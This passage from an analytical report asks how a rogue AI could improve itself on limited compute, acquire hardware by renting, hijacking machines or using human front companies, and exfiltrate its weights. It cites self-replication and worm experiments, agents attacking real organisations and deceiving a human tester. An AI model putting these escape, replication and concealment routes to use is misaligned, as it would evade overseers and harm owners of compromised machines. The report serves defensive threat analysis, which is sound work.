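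Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with Transformers, the kind behind today's language models. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to Transformers alone cut the compute needed 352-fold, and that a better balance between model size and training data cut it another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

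This is weaker evidence than it appears that limiting compute would slow a rogue AI. A run of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times larger than the one in the extrapolation, so a rogue AI training at that scale would get the full benefit of Transformers. The experiments also used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The study still suggests that future improvements may favor whoever has the most compute, and that small experiments may not show which ideas will work well at scale.

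The size of this effect is disputed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP that would have needed 10^26 with the previous year's methods, a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real difference is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, when compute has grown only a little.

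*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. In that case, a rogue AI confined to a few hundred chips could look for methods that work well at that scale, though nobody knows how many remain to be found.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets people with less money or hardware reach a capability that only the largest developers had before. The performance effect lets everyone get more capability from the hardware they already have, so the largest developers can also build more capable models than before.

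Suppose a rogue AI has enough hardware for training runs of 10^24 FLOP, a defender has enough for 10^26, and both train models six times more efficiently each year. After 2.6 years, the rogue AI can train a model as good as the defender's first one. By then the defender can train a model that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP, so its advantage is still 100-fold. If the defender also quadrupled its hardware every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025, its advantage would be more than 3,000-fold by then.

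Whether this lead protects anyone depends on the kind of harm. In a direct contest, such as finding security holes before an intruder does, the defender's better models and greater number of copies are a large advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even where better models no longer help, the side with more compute can still run more of them. But some harms require only a fixed level of skill. A very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. For harms of that kind, the access effect eventually puts the needed capability within attackers' reach, and the defender's lead only gives time to prepare.

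The deadline may be close. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that Anthropic's figures undermine plans to publish new methods while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them, because more of the necessary clusters escape monitoring as they shrink. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the largest ones may still take more than 10^26 FLOP.

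The defender's lead also depends on having models it can trust. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to use advanced models for defense if those models are hard to control, and that the lead could shrink if leading developers put safety ahead of capability. A limit on everyone's training runs could also shrink it, because a rogue AI would keep getting more from its chips while the defenders' frontier models stopped advancing. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this effect could be partly offset, because stopping the growth of the largest runs might also slow the discovery of better methods, including those a rogue AI could copy.

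## Whether an AI with little compute could still improve itself

The efficiency gains of recent years came from an industry that could test its ideas on hundreds of thousands of chips. A rogue AI could run copies of itself as researchers, but with few chips it could run few experiments, and the copies would compete with the experiments for hardware. How much this would slow it down depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. Economists have tried to measure that at AI companies to find out whether there is likely to be a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by AI-made software advances on roughly fixed hardware. Their equations also give a rough idea of how well an AI with much less hardware could improve itself.

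### Research as a production process

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research at an AI company with an equation from growth economics:

- Yearly improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the company's algorithms. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. *F* is research effort, which combines research compute (*K*) with cognitive labor (*L*), the work of human or AI researchers. *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* reflects whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If *φ* is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and constant effort brings shrinking percentage gains. The exponent *λ* reflects how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice the effort if *λ* is 1 and four times the effort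 if *λ* is 0.5.

Compute and labor combine as follows:

- *F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight of compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).) The effect of *σ* is large. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and start out in equal amounts:

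| *σ* | Research effort with 100 times the labor and the same compute | Research effort with the same labor and 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10% |
| 2 | 30 times | 30% |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, *σ*, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a clever enough workforce can make up for much of the missing hardware. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. If *σ* were 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double the research effort with compute fixed.

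Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, labor grows along with *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would produce explosive growth on fixed hardware:

- If *σ* is above 1, growth is explosive when *φ* + *λ* > 1.
- If *σ* equals 1, growth is explosive when *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1.
- If *σ* is below 1, growth is explosive only when *φ* > 1.

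If compute and research labor are substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1), extra AI researchers can drive growth by themselves, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is exactly 1, extra researchers still help, but only in proportion to labor's weight. If compute and labor are complements (an elasticity below 1), fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can explode only if past progress makes new ideas easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too.

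### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers and a company doubles its compute per employee, *σ* is 1. If the company more than doubles it, *σ* is higher. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

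Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Raw compute may be the wrong input because a company that trains ever larger models also needs ever larger experiments to learn what works for them. With this version, they estimated *σ* at about −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

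Both versions start from the fact that AI companies shifted their spending from wages toward compute. Compute became much cheaper over the same years, so companies were buying more of the input whose price was falling, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured by the number of these experiments it can run, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace it.

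Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the second estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The first estimate drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would make the two inputs complements.

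Which of the two versions applies to a rogue AI depends partly on its aim. An AI that wanted to train a model as good as the best in the world would need experiments near that scale, and it wouldn't have enough compute to run many. An AI that only wanted to get more out of a few hundred chips could test its ideas at close to full size, because its largest possible training run would be small.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

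The condition for substitutes is often written in terms of a single number, the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*). If doubling the total research input doubles software efficiency, *r* is 1. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and slows when *r* is below 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research input by the number of published papers. Its central estimates for three fields of AI, as reported by Chan and colleagues, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is 1.89, for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields include values below 1, and the wider of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

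Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that heavily inspired residual connections, a component of modern language models. Their second measure uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, and their figures for it imply an *r* of about 0.95.

They also show how a compute bottleneck would change the result. If *σ* is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, then adding labor alone yields a third of the usual return. That puts all of their estimates below 1. On this assumption, even a frontier company couldn't set off an explosion on fixed hardware, and neither could a rogue AI.

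*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress: doing known tasks with less compute, and learning to do new ones. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires the value for each to exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would prevent an explosion.

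Tadepalli's model assumes a fixed human staff that does whatever AI cannot, but a rogue AI might have none. Research tasks in the model are complements, so if there were one essential task the AI could not do, no number of copies of the AI could make up for it. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A rogue AI of that period would have had to hire or deceive people to do much of the rest, or give up some lines of research.

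AI companies themselves don't seem to have reached self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out to 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the effect of each point appears to be growing.

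Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could accelerate at a frontier company that had fully automated its research, if neither compute nor data held it back. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and 1 − *φ* = 1.01. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then software is 512 times as efficient, and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

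### The same gain with 1% of the compute

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a rogue AI is as good at research as the automated workforce of a frontier company and starts with the same software, but has only a fraction *s* of the company's compute, both for running copies and for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, cutting both inputs to a fraction *s* cuts research effort to the same fraction, whatever the value of *σ*. Progress then runs at *s*^*λ* times the company's pace, so any given software gain takes *s*^(−*λ*) times as long.

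OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 can stand in for the frontier company:

| Share of frontier compute | H100-equivalents | Time to the 17-month gain if *λ* = 0.5 | Time if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,740,000 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 174,000 | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 17,400 | 14 years | 140 years |
| 0.1% | 1,740 | 45 years | 1,400 years |

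A lower *λ* helps the rogue AI because it means that most of the frontier company's extra researchers duplicate each other's work. *λ* might well be low at the scale of a frontier company. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. A workforce equal to millions of people would run into that limit much sooner than a small one.

The table combines two models that aren't quite consistent with each other. The 17 months come from a *λ* of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. A more consistent version keeps *r* at its average of about 1.4 and changes both exponents to match. If *λ* is 0.5, the frontier company then needs 28 months for the same gain, and the rogue AI with 1% of the compute needs about 24 years. If *λ* is 1, the company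 needs 21 months and the rogue AI about 176 years. The exact numbers mean little, but in every version an isolated AI with 1% of the compute takes more than a decade.

### How the AI could go faster

That delay depends heavily on the AI's hardware staying fixed. If the AI started with 1% of frontier compute and doubled its hardware every year, it would reach the same gain in about five years if *λ* is 0.5. If *λ* is 1, it would take less than seven years, compared with 140 on fixed hardware. Preventing the AI from adding chips therefore matters more than limiting how many it starts with.

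The calculation also assumes that the AI discovers everything for itself. At 1% of the compute, its first doubling of software quality would take almost four years if *λ* is 0.5 and 37 years if *λ* is 1. The rest of the world achieves a doubling in about 4.5 months, by the estimate Chan and colleagues use. A rogue AI could read published papers and code, and would gain far more from copying them than from its own research. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in early 2026, so most important methods seem to leak out or get rediscovered quickly. Copying would not put the AI ahead of everyone else, and the AI would still need enough compute to apply what it copied. But as long as other developers keep publishing, a lack of compute for experiments would do little to stop it from improving. If they kept their methods secret or stopped their research, the AI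 could improve only at the slow pace of its own research.

Better experiments could also save time. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that further research could plausibly improve the methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments themselves more efficient. This doesn't remove the bottleneck for a company at the frontier, because the same algorithms let it train a more capable model, and it then needs experiments relevant to that model. A rogue AI with a fixed goal, such as matching today's best model, would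 benefit more, because both the final training run and the experiments leading up to it would need less and less compute.

Many improvements to AI software may also remain undiscovered. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. If that is even roughly right, an AI with little compute would have plenty of room to improve but too little time to do it quickly.

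### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines individual discoveries instead of modeling research as a whole. It catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how much hardware the researchers used.

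Many of the experiments were tiny by current standards. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4×10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 11 hours at Barnett's figure of 10^15 per second. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues credited the Transformer with the largest efficiency gain, so a very valuable discovery can require little compute.

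Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Because the result is mathematically identical, nobody has to train a whole model to check that its quality holds up. Several still took a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method of dividing a training run among chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Six of the nine are techniques for training across many chips, so a rogue AI with few chips would have little use for them.

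Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. With no more than eight H100s, or no more operations than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, researchers could still have made about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute needed to develop an algorithmic innovation is rising, however. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. DeepSeek's 2024 method for storing context more compactly took 1.56×10^23 FLOP to develop, or more than seven months on eight H100s at peak speed. If the trends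 continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and eight H100s would need four years to run its experiments.

An AI with 1,000 H100s would be in a much better position than one with eight. Barnett's estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s 17 days at peak speed and eight H100s almost six years.

These totals leave out much of the compute used to develop the innovations. Barnett could count only what researchers published, so the totals omit failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and many later tests at larger scale. Some papers gave too little information for an estimate. Citation habits may also distort the sample, since DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations cataloged for its model. The catalog excludes the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose methods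 may have taken more compute. It also excludes everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to build reasoning models.

However, the researchers had little reason to save compute. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for innovations that suit small hardware. The published compute figures could therefore be higher than the discoveries required.

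Barnett's result also applies better to a whole research community than to a single rogue AI. Dozens of teams produced these innovations over about ten years, many working at the same time on their own hardware. A cap of eight H100s per team would have left the community with thousands of chips. An AI with one server would have to test the same ideas, and all the failed ones, on that server.

### Improving without retraining

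A rogue AI could also make itself more capable without training a successor. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed methods including better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Those gains were for the models of the time. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so an escaped frontier model would already have some of the benefit.

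*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews more recent work and groups these methods by how long the improvement lasts. When a model revises its own answer, the benefit ends with the task. When it updates its weights while working, the change may last for a session. Changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model, can accumulate indefinitely. A rogue AI could rewrite its harness with almost no compute beyond what it already uses to run.

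The difficulty in self-improvement is knowing whether a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study of nine models translating literature, revision improved style, fluency and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. Revision works much better when something outside the model can check the result, such as running a program to see whether it crashes.

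An AI could therefore improve most reliably at tasks like making its own software run faster, because it can measure speed directly. Lee and colleagues got more than three times as many tokens per second from one server by changing the number format and software. But some of these gains are limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of code that already uses half of a chip's potential, which can get at most twice as fast. The remaining gains may be much smaller in software that experts have already optimized. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that shortened the training of language models by 1%.

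It is less clear that an AI would get better at open-ended work just by doing a lot of it. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from repeated attempts. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports results suggesting that they struggle to do so. A rogue AI with that weakness could still save notes, tools and working code for later tasks. A cap on training compute would not prevent this, because it doesn't involve a training run.

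## How a rogue AI could get hardware outside its developer

A rogue AI that keeps adding chips can improve much faster than one with a fixed supply. The developer's security has to prevent it from diverting chips inside the developer's own data centers. Outside them, the AI could rent machines, break into other people's, or persuade people and companies to get hardware for it.

### Renting machines

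Renting is the quickest way to get good hardware, because a cloud company supplies the chips, the electricity and the fast links between chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the rent for two H100s as $5 to $8 an hour. At those prices, 24 H100s across three servers, enough to hold Kimi K3, would cost about $1,400 to $2,300 a day.

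The AI could earn that money through online work or get it by theft and fraud. How fast it could expand depends on how much each chip earns. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's calculation that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, or 15 times the current price. The current price is therefore about $17,000, so an AI that earned only $25,000 a year per chip would take in about 1.5 times its rent. If its customers paid monthly and it spent everything on more chips, its fleet would grow by half every month, from 8 chips to 100,000 in about two years. By then it would need an income of $2.5 billion a year, which would be very hard to earn or steal unnoticed.

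Patel's own conclusion is less favorable to a rogue AI. As AI becomes more capable, legitimate companies can also earn more from each chip, so they will bid up chip rents until little profit is left. Chips may already be getting scarce. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

A rogue AI can keep rented machines only while it can pay for them and the provider suspects nothing. Identity checks are meant to make renting harder, but a provider might not report what it finds. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario in which rogue AIs spread through the cloud, a provider notices odd workloads and cryptocurrency payments. Someone at the provider then copies the AI's weights and sells them instead of alerting the authorities.

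### Taking over other people's machines

Hijacked machines cost the AI nothing, but it has to break into them, install itself and keep running. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether current models can break into machines and install themselves.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave a model one prompt telling it to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. The target had suitable chips and a deliberately vulnerable web application, and the model had to find the weakness itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

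| Model | What it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself, on one A100 (an older Nvidia chip) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself, on two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

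These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 attempts. This makes sense for estimating what a rogue AI could do, since it would presumably not refuse. Breaking in was often easier than the later steps. Opus 4.6 gained full control of the target in 35 of its 36 runs. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 28 of 48, but 12 of those 28 runs failed later, nearly all because the copied model never started.

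Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and let it spread by itself. It copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next attack, until the researchers stopped the experiment.

Palisade's public simulator extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 simulated hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. An 81% success rate gives about that number if each round takes 45 minutes. But Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded only 19% of the time when it attacked by itself. At that rate, the same 12 hours would yield about 16 copies. The Opus result therefore shows that a frontier model can set up weaker helpers, which is less worrying than a frontier model copying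 itself.

The second experiment, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), tested a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each target. When it infects a machine with a suitable AI chip, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker machines, including household and office devices, send their queries to the nearest infected machine that can run the model. An ordinary infected laptop therefore extends the worm's reach but adds almost no computing power.

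Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some runs produced seven generations of copies. The worm also read security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Clark puts its success rate at about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying itself afterward, or about 37% for all three steps. Its success rate over a whole week was higher because other copies could retry machines that had resisted the first attack.

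### How much the experiments prove

Outside experts thought the Palisade result was less alarming than it sounded. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers told the models to replicate and directed them to machines with planted weaknesses. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, called the attacks fairly standard and said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself this way because it needs too much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would also create traffic that is easy to notice.

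Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no intrusion detection or other layers of defense, and they expect that finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would be the main bottleneck in the real world. But the objection about planted weaknesses became less convincing that summer, when agents broke out of tests and attacked real organizations. OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those incidents show that current models can get past some real defenses, though breaking in is only the first step toward running a copy.

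In reply to the concern about traffic, Air and colleagues say that large file transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that the agents varied how they moved the files. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which looks like ordinary use. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder.

This reply works better for small public models than for an escaped frontier model. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, and a file the size of Kimi K3's would take three and a half hours. A stolen closed model also couldn't be downloaded from Hugging Face, and few hijacked machines would have enough memory to run it. So a large rogue AI would probably use most hijacked machines to run smaller models that worked for it.

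The worm experiment has similar limits. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. Dividing a network into sealed-off parts, canceling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing security flaws would still block its spread. But removing one infected machine wouldn't stop the worm, because every machine that runs the model can support the others.

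### People and companies as helpers

People can do things that software can't, such as signing a lease, taking delivery of a server or plugging it in. The AI could pay people to do these things, deceive them into it, or work with people who share its aims. It might hire shoppers to buy gaming cards, or get someone to found an apparently normal AI startup that orders servers. Deception is plausible. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to trick a human into running malicious code.

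A front company could supply more hardware than the other routes, because it can place large orders without hiding that it wants AI chips. Hardware it owns is also harder to take away, since no cloud provider can switch it off. But buying costs more upfront than renting. At the H100's 2022 price of about $34,000, the 24 chips needed for Kimi K3 would cost over $800,000, as much as renting them for a year or more.

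Relying on helpers is also a risk for the AI, because an employee may become suspicious, ask for more money or talk to the police. A large company adds to that risk because it needs more employees, invoices and electricity. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Power use alone wouldn't identify the site, because hospitals, factories and cryptocurrency mines can draw as much. Intelligence services could probably still find data centers of about that size, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Finding smaller ones would require searches by local authorities.

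### Where the capacity is

Most AI chips are in large data centers that belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of those come from Google's own TPU chips, so an AI written for Nvidia chips would have to adapt its software to use them. The share in small sites is much less certain. If sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents held 5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, they would have a million, equivalent to 125,000 servers with eight H100s each.

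Gaming cards add to this total, because Epoch AI doesn't include them in its count of Nvidia chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists their share of the world's compute as an open question, but it can be estimated roughly. In a 2026 survey of users of the gaming platform Steam, 6.19% had cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, according to TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026). Such a card could hold Qwen3.6-27B, which takes about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. At those rates, the cards in every 100 million gaming computers would equal about 2 million H100s, or a tenth of the total for AI chips. The true figure is probably lower, because many cards with that much memory are older and slower.

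Cards with 16 gigabytes are more common, at 25.9% in Steam's July 2026 survey, but HotHardware suspects that the figure includes many machines without a separate graphics card. A 27-billion-parameter model would leave almost no room for context on a 16-gigabyte card.

Gaming cards also make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. Nvidia's gaming revenue reached a record $16 billion in the fiscal year that covered most of 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion*. If all of that revenue had come from high-end cards sold at $2,000 each, those cards would have added about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If recent trends continue, AI chip sales would add more than ten times as much in 2026.

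### Why slow links hurt training most

Scattered machines can run copies of the AI well if each machine holds a whole model, because the copies need to exchange only messages. The AI could also split a larger model across several machines, each holding some of its layers. For each token, one machine would send the next an intermediate result of perhaps 32 kilobytes, so a link carrying one gigabyte per second could handle about 30,000 tokens per second. Each copy would be slow because every token would have to pass through all the machines in turn, but many copies could run at once.

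Training one model across scattered machines requires far more communication. In the standard method, each machine processes different data, and then they all combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrections come to about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. The same link would take over half an hour to carry them, so 10,000 steps would take about 230 days in communication alone. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would be 80 times slower.

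The AI could cut the delay from 230 days to just over two by combining corrections only once every 100 steps, though the separate versions of the model would drift apart in between, which can make training less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could combine many distant clusters of 5,000 chips each. Slow links also don't prevent experiments that fit on a single server.

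### How large a share a rogue AI could win

AI safety researchers disagree about how well rogue AIs of roughly human ability would do in a world like today's. Some expect governments would find them very hard to eliminate. Untracked chips are spread around the world, and a rogue AI could work as hundreds of separate cells, each with its own machines, money and security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have often failed to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with great effort. People who think rogue AIs could survive this way can still expect the world to keep them away from most chips, especially as manufacturers and governments handle new chips more carefully.

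Skeptics reply that a rogue AI would be far behind companies with many more chips, and that each extra working copy would make it easier to detect. They think it is fairly easy to stop a criminal AI from paying for compute, even if crime itself is hard to prevent. They add that governments able to agree on slowing the leading AI companies could also agree to cut rogue AIs off from compute. Their opponents answer that slowing a few known companies is much easier than finding every hidden server.

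Existing estimates suggest that rogue AIs could survive but would struggle to compete. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* forecasts at most a few million rogue instances at around human level. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 15 workers per H100-equivalent, 3 million would need 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That is a very large workforce, but it would have less than an eighth of OpenAI's compute at that time. If it added no chips while the world total grew to 50 million, its share would fall to 0.4% within a year. However, a single server can keep a capable model running, so shutting rogue AIs out of 99% of the supply would not eliminate them.

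## Securing the data centers of AI developers

A rogue AI that stays in its developer's data centers has everything it needs to improve itself: its own weights, the newest chips with fast links between them, and the code, data and past experiments of the people who built it. One that leaves has to find hardware machine by machine. By Epoch AI's central estimate, 1% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 260,000 digital workers. Renting that much hardware elsewhere would cost about $300 million a year. Neither a chip registry nor a check on customers would detect a rogue AI using its developer's own chips.

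The AI could also learn research methods that the company has never published. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company can't isolate these methods in one file the way it can isolate weights. The methods are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads.

Developers can't simply keep AI systems away from this material, because the systems now do much of the research. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. OpenAI uses agents to help secure its future models, so a rogue AI might be working on the controls that confine it.

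### Keeping the weights from leaving

To run elsewhere, the AI has to get its weights out of the data center. How long that takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link:

- Transfer time = file size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second

A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could send Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in about two minutes, too fast for anyone to react. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take two weeks. At 1 megabit per second, it would take almost five months, which is longer than open-weight models have recently lagged behind the best closed ones.

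Such a strict limit is practical only for machines that send out little data. Epoch AI estimated 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. If a tenth of them reached customers as text, at about four bytes each, the company would send out 7.6 terabytes a day, nearly five times the size of K3's file. Stolen weights would be hard to spot in that traffic by volume alone. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping unreleased models on a separate research network and by limiting how much data each machine and account can send out, as well as the total.

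Traffic limits don't protect small secrets. A valuable research method may be only a few lines of code, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights. Traffic limits also don't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

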